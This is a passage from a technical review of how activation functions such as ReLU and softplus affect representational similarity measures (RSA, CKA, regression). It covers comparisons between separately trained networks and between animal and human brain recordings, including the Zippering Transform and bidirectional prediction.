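In 2009 Cho and Saul, in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning*, derived $\kappa$ for ReLU so that a support vector machine, a type of classifier that needs only the inner products between stimuli, could imitate an infinitely wide network. Without the factor of 2 in their definition, the formula is

$$\kappa(\rho) = \frac{\sqrt{1-\rho^2} + (\pi - \arccos\rho)\,\rho}{2\pi}$$

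$\kappa$ is easy to check at three values of $\rho$. At $\rho = 1$ the two responses are equal, so $\kappa$ is the average of the squared rectified activity, 1/2. At $\rho = 0$ they are independent, so $\kappa$ is the square of the mean, $1/(2\pi)$ or about 0.159. At $\rho = -1$ one of the two is always zero after rectification, so $\kappa$ is zero.

| $\rho$ | $\kappa(\rho)$ | Distance before ReLU | Distance after ReLU |
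|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.304 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 0 | 0.159 | 1.41 | 0.83 |
| −0.5 | 0.054 | 1.73 | 0.94 |
| −1 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

ReLU preserves the order of the distances but squeezes the larger ones together, which lowers Pearson RSA only slightly. If the stimuli are spread evenly over a sphere in three dimensions, the Pearson correlation between the squared distances before and after ReLU is 0.98. In 100 dimensions it is 0.999, because most pairs of stimuli are close to perpendicular and $\kappa$ is almost straight over that narrow range of $\rho$. For the exponential $\exp(\sigma x)$ with $\sigma = 2$, $\kappa(\rho) = e^{4(1+\rho)}$ bends far more, and the Pearson correlation is 0.75 in three dimensions and about 0.96 in 100. Spearman RSA is one in every case.

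Linear regression treats these copies much more harshly. When the stimulus space has many dimensions, the original units explain only 73% of the variance of their rectified copies and 7% for the exponential, as they did for the population of independent units. The reason lies in a power series. *Toward Deeper Understanding of Neural Networks* (2016) shows that, for any $f$, $\kappa$ is a sum of powers of $\rho$ with no negative coefficients. For ReLU it begins

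$$\kappa(\rho) = \frac{1}{2\pi} + \frac{\rho}{4} + \frac{\rho^2}{4\pi} + \frac{\rho^4}{48\pi} + \dots$$

The coefficient of $\rho$ measures the part of the copy that is linear in the original. The regression $R^2$ is this coefficient divided by the sum of all the coefficients except the constant, which gives 0.25/0.341, or 0.73. The higher powers of $\rho$ count as error in regression, but they don't lower the Spearman RSA score, because they change how steeply $\kappa$ rises without ever making it fall.

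A perfect Spearman score is also poor evidence that the transformation was monotone. The series has no negative coefficients, so $\kappa$ cannot fall as $\rho$ goes from 0 to 1, whatever the function. Squaring the activity is not monotone, but it keeps the distances in order as long as no two stimuli have a negative cosine. The function $\sin(ax)$ rises and falls repeatedly, but its $\kappa$ is $e^{-a^2}\sinh(a^2\rho)$, which increases over the whole range from −1 to 1. A population passed through a sine therefore gets the same perfect score as one passed through ReLU.

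Stacking layers gives another example. Under ReLU with random weights, two perpendicular stimuli have patterns with a cosine of 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. *Toward Deeper Understanding of Neural Networks* proves that repeating a layer drives the cosine between the patterns of any two distinct, non-opposite stimuli to the same value, which is 1 for ReLU. In an infinitely wide network, Spearman RSA between the input and the fiftieth layer would still be 1, even though all the stimuli produce almost the same pattern at that layer.

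### Unequal lengths, biases and small populations

The argument needs inputs of equal length. If the lengths differ, each distance depends on two lengths as well as an angle, so no single function $\kappa$ applies to all pairs. Cho and Saul's formula for ReLU makes this effect easy to calculate, because it gives the average product of two rectified responses as $\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert\,\kappa(\rho)$.

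Let A be an image whose feature vector has length 1, B an unrelated image with a perpendicular vector of the same length, and C the same image as A at 2.3 times the contrast. Before ReLU, the distance from A is 1.30 to C and 1.41 to B. After ReLU, it is 0.92 to C and 0.83 to B, so the unrelated image is now nearer, no matter how many units the population has. This happens because ReLU multiplies the distance between any two contrasts of the same image by 0.71, but multiplies the distance between A and B by 0.58. The mismatch is extreme for a step function, which makes A and C identical because, as Cho and Saul point out, it gives every input the same length.

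Comparing the cosines between activity patterns instead of their distances solves the problem for ReLU. The lengths then cancel, because doubling the input to ReLU doubles its output, and the cosine after ReLU is $2\kappa(\rho)$, which rises with $\rho$. The lengths don't cancel for functions without that doubling property, such as the exponential. They also don't cancel when units have biases (constants added to their summed inputs), because a bias changes a strong input proportionally less than a weak one.

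With inputs of equal length, many biases are harmless. If every unit has the same bias $b$, then $f(x+b)$ is also a monotone function of $x$. If each unit draws its bias independently from a normal distribution, *Toward Deeper Understanding of Neural Networks* shows that the biases replace $\rho$ with $(1-\beta)\rho + \beta$, where $\beta$ is the share of the input variance due to the biases. This narrows the range of $\rho$ but preserves its order. *Analysis and Extension of Arc-Cosine Kernels for Large Margin Classification* (2011) gives similar formulas for other biased activation functions and for smoothed ones.

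The problem arises when a unit's bias depends on its weights, as it can in a trained network. Suppose training gave large negative biases to the units that respond mainly to colour. ReLU would silence most of them, so two objects that differ in colour would move closer together relative to two that differ in shape. ReLU is still monotone and the same for every unit, but its effect on a distance now depends on the direction of the difference.

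Small populations cause a different kind of error, because the average over units has not converged. The 2016 work bounds how many units are needed to bring the average product within $\varepsilon$ of its limit. For ReLU, the number grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$ and with the square of the number of layers, so halving the error takes four times as many units. Detecting small differences between distances therefore takes large populations. For example, if one pair of stimuli has $\rho = 0$ and a separate pair has $\rho = 0.1$, the two distances come out in the wrong order about one time in six with 1,000 rectified units, and about once in a thousand with 10,000.

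### Independent units again

In the previous section every unit was independent of every other, and the rectified copy had a CKA of 0.73. RSA gives a similar score. For two stimuli, the inner product of the original patterns is a sum of $p$ independent terms, one per unit. So is the inner product of the centred rectified patterns. Across pairs of stimuli, the first has variance $p$, the second has variance $0.341^2p$, and their covariance is $p/4$. The Pearson correlation between them is

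$$\frac{p/4}{\sqrt{p}\,\sqrt{0.341^2\,p}} = \frac{0.25}{0.341} \approx 0.73$$

This equals the CKA because, with unlimited stimuli, linear CKA is the Pearson correlation between the two systems' centred inner products. Ordinary RSA correlates distances, which also depend on how strongly the population responds to each stimulus, and ReLU distorts these response strengths too. The Pearson correlation between the squared distances is 0.68 for any number of units, and the Spearman correlation approaches 0.67 as the population grows.

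So a population with a million units can have a Spearman score of 0.67 or of one, depending on how many units there are for each dimension of the stimulus space. If the dimensions far outnumber the units, random weight vectors are nearly perpendicular and the units are nearly independent. Each added unit then adds a new aspect of the stimuli along with a new distortion, so the distortions don't average out. If the units far outnumber the dimensions, each aspect of the stimuli reaches many units in many different mixtures, and the distortions average to $\kappa$. The table gives the scores of the rectified copy for a stimulus space with many dimensions, inputs of equal length and unlimited stimuli.

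| Units per stimulus dimension | CKA | Pearson RSA, squared distances | Spearman RSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 (independent units) | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.996 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The $R^2$ for predicting the copy from the original is 0.73 in every row. Ranking the distances does no better than Pearson's correlation here. When there are few units per dimension, the distortion looks like random scatter in the distances, and ranking doesn't remove scatter.

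### What the order of the distances determines

Psychologists faced the problem of judging how alike two representations are from only the order of their distances when people could say which of two pairs of objects was more alike but could not put a number on the difference. In 1962 Shepard's *The Analysis of Proximities* described a computer program that reconstructs the positions of points when the only data are some unknown monotone function of the distances between them. In 1964 his colleague Joseph Kruskal turned the method into a search for the positions that minimise "stress", the misfit between the distances in the reconstruction and the closest set of numbers in the required order.

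The reconstructions were surprisingly precise, and Shepard later offered an explanation for the ideal case in which the points fill the whole space. Arias-Castro, Berenfeld and Kane (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Multidimensional Scaling, Including Internal Unfolding and External Unfolding*, recount his argument:

1. Suppose a map moves every point to a new position in the same space and keeps the order of all distances.
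2. Pairs at equal distances must then stay at equal distances, so all points on a sphere around some centre end up on a sphere around the new centre.
3. The only maps that turn every sphere into a sphere are similarities (combinations of rotation, reflection, shift and uniform scaling) and maps that also turn space inside out around some sphere.
4. Turning space inside out changes which of two concentric spheres is the larger, which breaks the order. Only similarities remain.

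Arias-Castro and colleagues prove the conclusion under weaker conditions. They require only that the points fill some small ball within the space and that we know, for each point, which of any two others is closer.

The theorem explains the single-unit example with responses of 0, 1 and 3. A function that preserves which gaps are larger, smaller or equal must keep equal gaps equal, and only a straight line does that. Any curved function will reorder some distances once there are enough stimuli. If a population's activity fills a region with as many dimensions as there are units, applying a monotone function to each unit must also lower Spearman RSA, unless the function is a straight line with the same steepness for every unit.

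The wide population can keep its order perfectly under ReLU, even though ReLU is not a similarity, because the theorem requires both sets of points to lie in spaces of the same dimension, and ReLU bends the stimulus space into new dimensions. For example, stimuli arranged in a flat circle produce rectified patterns that no longer fit in a plane. *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling* (Coda and Arias-Castro, 2026) proves a version of the theorem for points of equal length, which the derivation of $\kappa$ also assumed. If both sets of points fill part of a sphere in the same number of dimensions, the order of the cosines determines them up to rotation and reflection. A perfect Spearman score therefore means much more when both representations have the same low dimension than when one of them may have bent into extra dimensions.

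Experiments use a finite number of stimuli, so the guarantee is only approximate. Kleindessner and Luxburg (2014), in *Uniqueness of Ordinal Embedding*, proved a conjecture from the 1960s that the order of all distances approximately determines a large finite set of points, up to a similarity transformation. Arias-Castro (2015), in *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding*, showed that the error is at most proportional to the largest gap that the points leave in the region they sample. Halving that gap takes about twice as many stimuli in one dimension, but about a thousand times as many in ten.

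With few stimuli and many units, the rank order of the distances determines very little about a representation. If three stimuli have distances of 3, 4 and 5 in one representation and 1, 9 and 9.5 in another, the Spearman correlation is one as long as the distances rank the same way. The distances among 100 stimuli can take any order in a population of 99 or more units, even if they are all within half a percent of one another. Spearman RSA could therefore be one even if one representation separated faces from houses by a wide margin and the other barely distinguished any stimulus from any other. In a real recording, noise would swamp such tiny differences and lower the score, but this wouldn't happen in a comparison between two noiseless networks.

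### Topological RSA

Topological RSA deliberately applies a monotone function to the distances, whereas the methods so far only tolerate one. Lin (2023), in *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond*, replaces each distance in the RDM with a value between 0 and 1. Distances below a lower threshold $l$ become 0, distances above an upper threshold $u$ become 1, and those in between increase linearly. If $l$ is zero and $u$ is the largest distance, the result is the original RDM up to scale. If the thresholds are equal, the result shows only which stimuli are neighbours.

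Lin does this because differences among very small distances are mostly noise, while differences among very large ones hardly matter, since a reader of the activity can already tell those stimuli apart almost perfectly. The remaining differences are closer to the topology of the representation, meaning how its parts connect regardless of bending and stretching. Lin illustrates this with 40 stimuli along a figure of eight. In one version the curve crosses itself, and in the other the two strands pass close by without touching. The ordinary RDMs of the two are nearly the same, but a low upper threshold reveals the crossing. Bending the figure changes the RDM a lot but leaves the connections unchanged.

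This is promising for monotone distortion. A continuous, strictly monotone function on each unit can bend and stretch a representation but cannot join separate parts or split a connected one. ReLU can join separate parts because it sets different negative values to zero. Continuous, strictly monotone functions therefore preserve topology even when they change the order of distances. However, the method uses thresholds on distances, which only approximate topology. For the responses 0, 1 and 3, placing both thresholds at 80% of the largest distance gives the same table before and after the square root, because only the two shorter distances changed order. In the three-unit example, no threshold that separates any of the pairs gives matching tables.

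Lin tested the method on fMRI recordings of eight visual and temporal brain regions in 24 people. For each person, a classifier trained on the others had to identify each region from its distance table. In a parallel test, the task was to identify the layers of a convolutional network, using ten copies trained from different random seeds. Regions and layers could be identified about as accurately from the transformed tables as from ordinary RDMs, so much of the detail in the distances was not needed for this purpose. Neither test distorted the activity of individual units, so neither measures how well the method withstands a unit-wise monotone function. Continuous deformations that mix the units in complicated ways also leave topology unchanged, so a topological match is even weaker evidence than a rank match that a unit-wise function was the cause.

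### Pearson or Spearman

Spearman RSA is the better choice when the distortion changes the distances by a monotone function. This can happen because the distortion acts on the distances directly, or because averaging over many units per stimulus dimension turns it into such a function. Pearson's correlation then falls below one unless the function is a straight line. For the exponential copy in three dimensions, Pearson's correlation is 0.75 and Spearman's is one.

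Spearman's correlation can't distinguish a model in which faces and houses form two tight clusters far apart from one in which every face is only slightly further from the houses than from the other faces, if the distances have the same order in both. Ranking therefore removes the evidence for a hypothesis about how strongly categories separate. Pearson's correlation keeps the relative sizes of the differences between distances but, like Spearman's, ignores a constant added to every distance. It would also give a perfect score to the nearly indistinguishable stimuli described above, if their tiny differences were proportional to the original ones.

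Squaring the distances in an RDM can change Pearson's score but not Spearman's, because squaring keeps their order. Functions such as the step or rounding can produce tied distances when there are few units. The usual Spearman coefficient favours models that predict ties, so a variant that averages over random tie-breaks gives a fairer comparison.

When units are independent, RSA can rank a rectified copy below a model that shares only some of the original's units, whether it uses Pearson or Spearman correlation. If a competitor shares a fraction $q$ of its units with the original and the rest are unrelated, the Pearson correlation between the squared distances is $q$. The rectified copy scores 0.68, so it ranks below any competitor that shares more than 68% of the units. Spearman gives almost the same cut-off, because in a large population it lowers both scores in the same way. RSA therefore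 penalises the rectified copy more than CKA does, where the cut-off was 73%, and much more than Procrustes distance, where it was 86%. With many units per stimulus dimension and inputs of equal length, the copy's Spearman score is close to one and few competitors could outrank it. To find out which case applies, a researcher can estimate the dimension of the stimulus set from the activity and compare it with the number of units recorded.

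## Two networks trained from different random seeds

The calculations so far compared a population with a distorted copy of itself. Separately trained networks are harder to compare because nobody knows in advance how their units correspond. Suppose one network's pre-activations are a linear mixture of the other's, and both pass through a monotone activation function. The linear relation then holds between the pre-activations, but the outputs being compared have each been transformed by a monotone function.

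A group at Stanford University has studied this case since 2022 to learn what kind of function relates the same brain area in two animals. The group used networks as stand-ins for animals because an experimenter can record every unit of a network for any number of images.

### Before and after the activation function

In *Modelling inter-animal variability*, Sagastuy-Brena, Thobani and colleagues (2022) trained several copies of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network that predicts activity in the mouse visual cortex well. The copies differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the order of the training images. For each pair of copies, they used ridge regression to predict the units in a layer of one copy from the same layer of the other, then scored the predictions on new images.

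The predictions were much better when both sides of the regression used pre-activations than when both used post-activations. The authors concluded that ReLU masks how similar the networks are, because it sets most units to zero for most images. Pre-activation scores also levelled off with less data, at about 200 images and 100 units, compared with about 500 of each for post-activations.

This result could be due to either the information that ReLU discards or its nonlinear shape. Softplus is also nonlinear, but it can be inverted exactly, so it discards no information. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2024), in *Predictivity and specificity for model-brain alignment methods*, therefore offer a cleaner test, although they chose softplus because it resembles real neurons. A neuron's input is noisy, so it sometimes fires even when its average input is below the firing threshold. When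 the group simulated such a neuron, allowing at most one spike per millisecond, softplus matched the spike counts at low firing rates better than ReLU or an exponential.

The new networks added noise after each softplus, with a variance equal to the mean response, roughly as in real spike counts. The group trained them until they performed as well as the ReLU version. It then recorded their responses to 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, fitted the regressions on 80% of the responses and tested them on the other 20%. The comparison used only the units that respond to the centre of the image, which had given almost the same scores as whole layers in the earlier work.

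At every layer, the pre-activations of the two networks were close to linearly related, but the post-activations were only moderately so. The linear similarity therefore fell after each activation function and rose again in the next layer's pre-activations.

The bend in the activation function is the likely cause of the divergence, since noise cannot account for it and softplus loses no information. The group averaged responses over 50 repetitions and multiplied the softplus outputs by 100 before adding noise, so for a unit with standard normal pre-activations, the noise added at that layer would be less than 0.1% of the variance. The 2022 ReLU networks had no such noise and showed the same divergence.

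Measuring similarity between the same networks on the same images just before and just after the activation function gives stronger evidence than a single score, which noise or missing units could explain equally well. The two measurements together rule out most such alternatives. Missing features, for example, would lower the score at both points.

### Which linear relations survive an activation function

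If two sets of pre-activations are linearly related, it may seem surprising that applying the same function to both should spoil the relation. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out when it does. Let $z$ be the list of pre-activations for one image, $\sigma$ the activation function and $A$ an invertible matrix. The linear relation survives if some other invertible matrix $B$ satisfies

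$$\sigma(Az) = B\,\sigma(z) \quad \text{for every } z.$$

The matrices $A$ for which such a $B$ exists form the *intertwiner group* of the activation function. For ReLU, the group includes the matrix that swaps two units and doubles one of them. ReLU applies the same function to every unit, so swapping units before or after it gives the same result, and doubling a unit's input doubles its output. A sigmoid levels off at 0 and 1, so doubling its input does not double its output, and its group is smaller.

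| Activation function | Linear maps that remain linear after it |
|---|---|
| None | Any invertible map |
| ReLU or leaky ReLU | Reordering the units and scaling each by a positive number |
| Cube, $x^3$ | Reordering the units and scaling each by any number except zero |
| Sigmoid | Reordering the units |
| Softplus | Reordering the units |

None of the functions in the last four rows allows a map that mixes units. Godfrey and colleagues prove that this holds for any activation function that is not a constant or a straight line, provided that it has a slope everywhere except at a few points. The proof takes the slope of both sides of the equation. If $a_{ij}$ and $b_{ij}$ are the entries of $A$ and $B$, then

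$$\sigma'\Big(\sum_k a_{ik}z_k\Big)\,a_{ij} = b_{ij}\,\sigma'(z_j).$$

Suppose row $i$ of $A$ mixes units $j$ and $k$. Changing $z_k$ alone changes the input to $\sigma'$ on the left, and so changes the value of $\sigma'$ for some choices of $z_k$, but the right side does not change. The two sides cannot stay equal, so each row of $A$ has only one nonzero entry.

Softplus does not appear in their table, but its row follows from the theorem once we check whether softplus permits scaling. For very negative $z$, softplus is almost equal to $e^z$, so scaling the input by $\lambda$ gives about $e^{\lambda z}$. This is a fixed multiple of $e^z$ only if $\lambda$ is 1, so softplus does not permit scaling by any other factor.

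The table below gives a numerical example of the problem with two units. Unit 1 of network B receives the difference between network A's two pre-activations, and unit 2 receives their sum, which amounts to a 45-degree rotation with uniform scaling. Both networks then apply ReLU.

| Stimulus | Network A, before | Network A, after | Network B, before | Network B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 2, 4 | 2, 4 |
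| House | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| Chair | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | −2, 4 | 0, 4 |

In network A's output, the house lies halfway between the face and the chair. A linear map, with or without a shift, sends midpoints to midpoints. Unit 1 of network B responds 2 to the face and 0 to the chair, so a linear map that fits both would predict 1 for the house, but the actual response is 0. No function, linear or nonlinear, can predict network A's outputs exactly from network B's, because the house and the chair have identical outputs in network B but different outputs in network A.

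With softplus, unit 1 of network B would respond 0.69 to the house and 0.13 to the chair. The two stimuli remain distinct and an exact map exists in both directions, but the map is nonlinear.

In a large population, the independent normal units used earlier give an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose that a rotation mixing very many units relates the two sets of pre-activations, so that regression between them has an $R^2$ of 1. Regression from one network's pre-activations to the other's ReLU outputs has an $R^2$ of 0.73, as before. Between the two sets of outputs, the loss occurs twice. The covariance between two ReLU outputs whose inputs have a small correlation $\rho$ is about $\rho/4$, and the squared correlations between one unit of network B and all the units of network A add up to 1. Hence

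$$R^2 = \frac{(1/4)^2}{0.341^2} \approx 0.73^2 \approx 0.54$$

Softplus is closer to linear over the same range and gives about 0.85. ReLU units with a mean input of −1, which output zero for most inputs, give only about 0.14. This agrees with Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues' suggestion that sparse activity hides the similarity between networks. Trained layers can score higher because their units overlap in what they respond to, and a sum of many nonlinear functions can approximate another nonlinear function.

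The theorem also helps to interpret the Stanford results. If different seeds merely put the same units in a different order, the relation between two networks would survive softplus intact, and post-activations would match as well as pre-activations. They match much less well, so the relation between the networks must mix units. (The theorem concerns all possible inputs. On a restricted set of images, more relations can survive. ReLU changes nothing, for instance, if every pre-activation is positive.)

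Godfrey and colleagues tested whether the distinction matters in a working network. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and altered the weights feeding into one layer's activation function. In one case they reordered the units and scaled them by positive factors, and in another they applied a random rotation. They then retrained only the later layers. The network recovered far more of its original accuracy after reordering and scaling than after rotation, because reordering and positive scaling pass through ReLU as a linear map that the later weights can undo, while a rotation before ReLU cannot be undone this way.

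### Stitching two networks together

A different experiment, called *stitching*, tests whether one network can use another's representation. Godfrey and colleagues took two networks trained from different seeds, fed an image through the early layers of the first, and passed the result through a linear map into the later layers of the second. They froze both networks and trained only the map. The combined network's accuracy indicates how well the map translates the first network's representation into the second's.

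The individual networks classified 91.3% of test images correctly. Across 32 pairs, stitching after ReLU with an unrestricted linear map of the channels (groups of units that apply the same filter across the image) kept nearly all of that accuracy. When the map could only reorder and positively scale the channels, accuracy fell by less than ten percentage points at all layers but one. Linear maps through very few dimensions did worse than these restricted maps, even though they had more free parameters. For a layer with 64 channels, for example, the restricted map has 64 scaling factors, while a linear map through a single dimension has 127 free parameters.

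Reordering and scaling therefore account for much of the difference between two seeds, but not all of it. Godfrey and colleagues found further support for this using a version of Procrustes similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. When they scaled each channel to the same size and allowed only reordering, the similarity was 0.62 at an early layer and 0.44 at a later one. Allowing any rotation gave 0.77 and 0.51. The gap in stitching accuracy was larger in residual networks, which add a layer's input back to its output.

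Unrestricted stitching after ReLU worked almost perfectly, whereas ridge regression after ReLU or softplus explained only a moderate share of the variance. These results are compatible because the stitching map only has to keep the final classification correct, so errors in features that the later layers ignore don't matter, while regression counts errors in every unit. One network may therefore still be able to use the other's features when the $R^2$ between their layers is moderate.

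This may help to explain why the networks agree again at the next layer. The intertwiner groups explain why the networks diverge, but they do not imply that the next set of weights will bring them back together. Training presumably does that, since each network learns weights suited to its own outputs and both learn the same task. The earlier result for wide populations suggests how this could work. With enough units, the distances between stimuli hardly depend on which random mixture of features each unit receives, so two layers can pass almost the same geometry to the next layer even though their individual units respond differently.

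### The Zippering Transform

If the activation function causes the mismatch, a comparison can take it into account. An early attempt by Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues predicted first whether a ReLU unit would be active at all, and then how strongly it would respond. This scored slightly higher than ridge regression on post-activations. The group's later method, the *Zippering Transform*, works backwards and forwards through softplus:

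1. Undo softplus in the source network. If $y$ is a unit's average response, after removing the factor of 100, its estimated pre-activation is $x = \ln(e^y - 1)$.
2. Form a weighted sum of these estimates for each unit of the target network.
3. Apply softplus to the sum and restore the factor of 100, which gives the predicted response $\hat y = 100\,\ln(1 + e^{\theta^\top x})$. The fitting procedure chooses the weights $\theta$ that make the observed responses most probable.

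In the two-unit example with softplus, the units in network A respond to the chair with 1.31 and 3.05. Inverting softplus gives 1 and 3. Their difference is −2, and applying softplus to it gives 0.13, the response of unit 1 in network B. A linear regression on the outputs can match this unit's responses to three stimuli, but it would fail with more stimuli because the relationship is nonlinear.

The fitted part is a generalised linear model, a regression that passes its weighted sum through a fixed function. It assumes Poisson noise, whose variance equals its mean, so an error of a given size is penalised less when the expected response is large.

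Nobody knows the exact activation function of a real neuron, so the group also built an approximate version. It replaces the first step with the Yeo–Johnson transformation, which for responses of zero or more is

$$T_\lambda(y) = \frac{(y+1)^\lambda - 1}{\lambda}$$

or $\ln(y+1)$ when $\lambda$ is zero. The procedure picks $\lambda$ for each unit so that its responses across stimuli come as close as possible to a normal distribution. The idea is that pre-activations are roughly normal and the activation function skews them, so removing the skew should roughly undo the function. In the softplus networks, where the true pre-activations are known, this raised their correlation with the responses almost as much as inverting softplus exactly.

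$T_\lambda$ is strictly monotone, so the approximate method applies a separate monotone correction to each source unit. These corrections come from a one-parameter family, so the method could not correct an arbitrary monotone distortion. It also relies on the distribution of the responses, which depends on the stimuli. If a unit's pre-activations were themselves strongly skewed, the correction would remove a real feature of the representation.

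In comparisons by Thobani and colleagues, ridge regression predicted post-activations better than soft matching, which pairs individual units across the two networks. Methods that allowed for the activation function did better still, and the version that was exact at both ends did best. To estimate a ceiling, the group trained a seven-layer network to predict one population from the other. Such a network can learn very complicated relations, so its score indicates how much of the activity is predictable at all. That flexibility also makes it a poor measure of similarity, because a high score could come from computation that the mapping network adds.

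### Recognising the same layer in another network

A more flexible map will usually predict better, so accuracy alone cannot show that the Zippering Transform is the right one. The group addresses this with the *inter-animal transform class*, the strictest set of functions that can still map accurately between the same brain area in different members of a population. They then treat a model as another member of the population, so the same functions should map the model to a brain and the brain to the model.

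Under this definition, a measure should ignore the differences that occur between members of the population. For the softplus networks, these include a linear mixing of pre-activations and the nonlinearity that softplus introduces on both sides of it, but not monotone functions in general. The definition assumes that the same area in two animals should count as the same. If two animals use different codes, a class of transformations broad enough to relate them would hide the difference.

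To check that a class is not too wide, Thobani and colleagues tested whether it keeps different layers apart. They used the silhouette score, a standard measure of how well data fall into groups. For one network's responses at one layer, let $a$ be the average dissimilarity to the same layer in other networks, and $b$ the average dissimilarity to the most similar other layer. The score is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

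A score near 1 means the same layer looks similar across networks and other layers look different. A score below zero means some other layer looks more similar than the matching layer does. This is a version of the ranking test in which the same layer in another network is the distorted copy and a different layer is the competitor.

Strict measures may not separate representations best, contrary to the usual expectation, and the silhouette formula shows why. Suppose that a flexible measure gives a dissimilarity of 0.2 for the same layer and 0.5 for the nearest other layer, so the silhouette score is 0.6. A strict measure that gives high dissimilarities for almost all pairs might give 0.7 and 0.8, which lowers the score to 0.125. In this made-up case, the strict measure gives a larger dissimilarity for the wrong layer but separates it less well from the right one.

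In the two networks, ridge regression on post-activations had a higher silhouette score than soft matching, and ridge regression on pre-activations scored higher still. Accounting for the activation function raised both the silhouette score and the predictability of post-activations. The group's best transform came close to the Pareto frontier, where neither quality can improve without reducing the other. Ignoring this particular monotone distortion therefore did not make the measure confuse layers.

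How far this carries over to animals depends on whether a change of seed resembles the difference between two brains. Animals differ in genes, experience and anatomy, but the networks all had the same architecture and training images. The group acknowledges this gap and plans to build a more realistic model of how individuals vary. It also tested only a handful of transform classes, so a better one may lie between those it tried. It hopes to search for the best class automatically, which would require much larger recordings.

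### Mice

Thobani and colleagues tested the same methods on recordings from 31 mice, made with Neuropixels probes, which can record many neurons at once. The probes recorded from six visual areas while the mice viewed 118 images, and the researchers averaged each response over 50 presentations. They recorded only about 50 neurons per area in each mouse, so they pooled the neurons of all the other mice to predict those of one.

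The methods ranked in much the same order as in the networks. Soft matching predicted worst, ridge regression did substantially better, and the approximate Zippering Transform did best. In *Inter-animal transforms as a guide to model-brain comparison*, Sagastuy Brena, Nayebi and colleagues (2023) had already found that a generalised linear model with Poisson noise and a curved output function did substantially better than linear regression.

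These results fit the idea that the inputs to neurons in two mice are linearly related and that firing distorts the relation. But the evidence is weaker than in the network experiments, because the recordings contain spikes, not the summed inputs that produced them. The approximate Zippering Transform also makes three changes that could each improve predictions of spike counts. It removes skew from the predictors, applies a nonlinearity to the output and assumes a different kind of noise. Comparing versions that change one component at a time would show how much of the gain comes from the nonlinearity. Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues proposed testing the idea more directly by recording membrane potentials, the voltages that roughly correspond to pre-activations. If the idea is right, linear regression between animals should work better on the voltages than on the spikes.

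The recordings are also small. The group's 2022 simulations indicated that reliably measuring the similarity between animals would take at least 500 stimuli and 300 neurons from the same small patch of cortex. With only 118 stimuli, the absolute scores are low and uncertain, and the ranking of the methods is more informative than the scores themselves.

### People

To compare people, the group used the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large collection of functional MRI recordings. In seven visual areas, they predicted each person's responses to 1,000 photographs from every other person's responses. Soft matching again did poorly. This time the Zippering Transform came close to ridge regression but did not improve on it.

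Ridge regression was also best at recognising the same area in different people, and its scores tracked the distance between areas in the visual hierarchy more closely than soft matching scores did. Penalties that forced each prediction to use only a few voxels reduced both accuracy and the separation of areas. The group had only 1,000 response patterns, too few to fit a very flexible network as an upper bound, so all of its methods may have missed a nonlinear relation.

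The group suggests that fMRI is too coarse to reveal the effect of the activation function. Judging by the network results, this may be because a voxel pools many neurons, much as a pre-activation in the next layer sums many outputs. The networks agreed linearly at those pre-activations. If voxels behave similarly, failing to find a nonlinearity between two people's voxels would not be evidence against one between their neurons.

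### Predicting in both directions

Most studies only predict the brain from the model. Regression in this direction can give zero weight to any feature the neurons lack, so extra features do not lower the model's score. Predicting the model from the brain reveals these extra features. The earlier copy with missing units showed the same imbalance between the two directions.

The Stanford group compared four models with the mouse recordings: the AlexNet with ReLU, its softplus version, and two larger image-recognition networks. Soft matching showed larger differences between the models than ridge regression did when the models were used to predict the brain, but smaller differences when the brain was used to predict the models. Averaged over both directions, the two methods showed about equal differences.

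In the human data, the reverse direction, predicting the networks from the brain, made more of a difference. The group examined topographic networks, whose training encourages units with similar responses to sit near one another, as in the cortex. These networks scored about the same as ordinary ones when the group predicted the brain by ridge regression, but in the reverse direction those with an intermediate amount of spatial pressure scored clearly higher. Earlier studies had reached the same conclusion from one-to-one matching of units and from the layout of the cortex, though the matching gave every model much lower scores.

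Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, found that networks predict neurons in the monkey inferior temporal cortex much better than those neurons predict the networks' units. Prediction between two monkeys worked about equally well in both directions. The stimuli, described in York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), were 1,320 images of ten kinds of object against varied backgrounds, plus 300 drawings, outlines and other stylised versions. The units that the neurons could predict were also better at predicting human behaviour. Muzellec and Kar conclude that the networks rely partly on features that the brain does not use.

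An activation function could contribute to such an imbalance, since linear maps can undo some bends in one direction only, but a later experiment suggests that it is not the main cause. In *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) compared recordings from up to 168 sites in the monkey inferior temporal cortex with a network layer taken just before its ReLU. The recorded neurons explained only 12% of the variance in the network's units, and the ReLU at that layer cannot be the cause because it had not yet been applied. The neurons' activation functions could still lower the score, but rectifying a population of independent units left 73% of the original variance predictable. Missing features or too few recorded neurons are therefore likelier explanations for the 12% figure.

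Kostousov and colleagues then added a penalty during training that made the network's variance fall off more steeply from one principal component to the next, so that fewer components carried most of the activity. The neurons now explained up to 29% of the network's variance. The harmonic mean of the variance explained in the two directions, which penalises imbalance, rose from about 20% to 31%. The authors describe the accompanying loss in the usual direction as modest, but the harmonic means imply that it was large. A harmonic mean of 20% with 12% in one direction requires more than 50% in the other, whereas a harmonic mean of 31% with 29% requires only about a third.

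A model can therefore get a high reverse score without having acquired the brain's features, because a model with fewer effective dimensions gives the neurons less to predict. The same objection may apply to the topographic networks. Making neighbouring units respond alike could reduce the networks' effective dimension and so raise the reverse score, even if the remaining features are no closer to the brain's. Comparing models with the same effective dimension would help separate these explanations.

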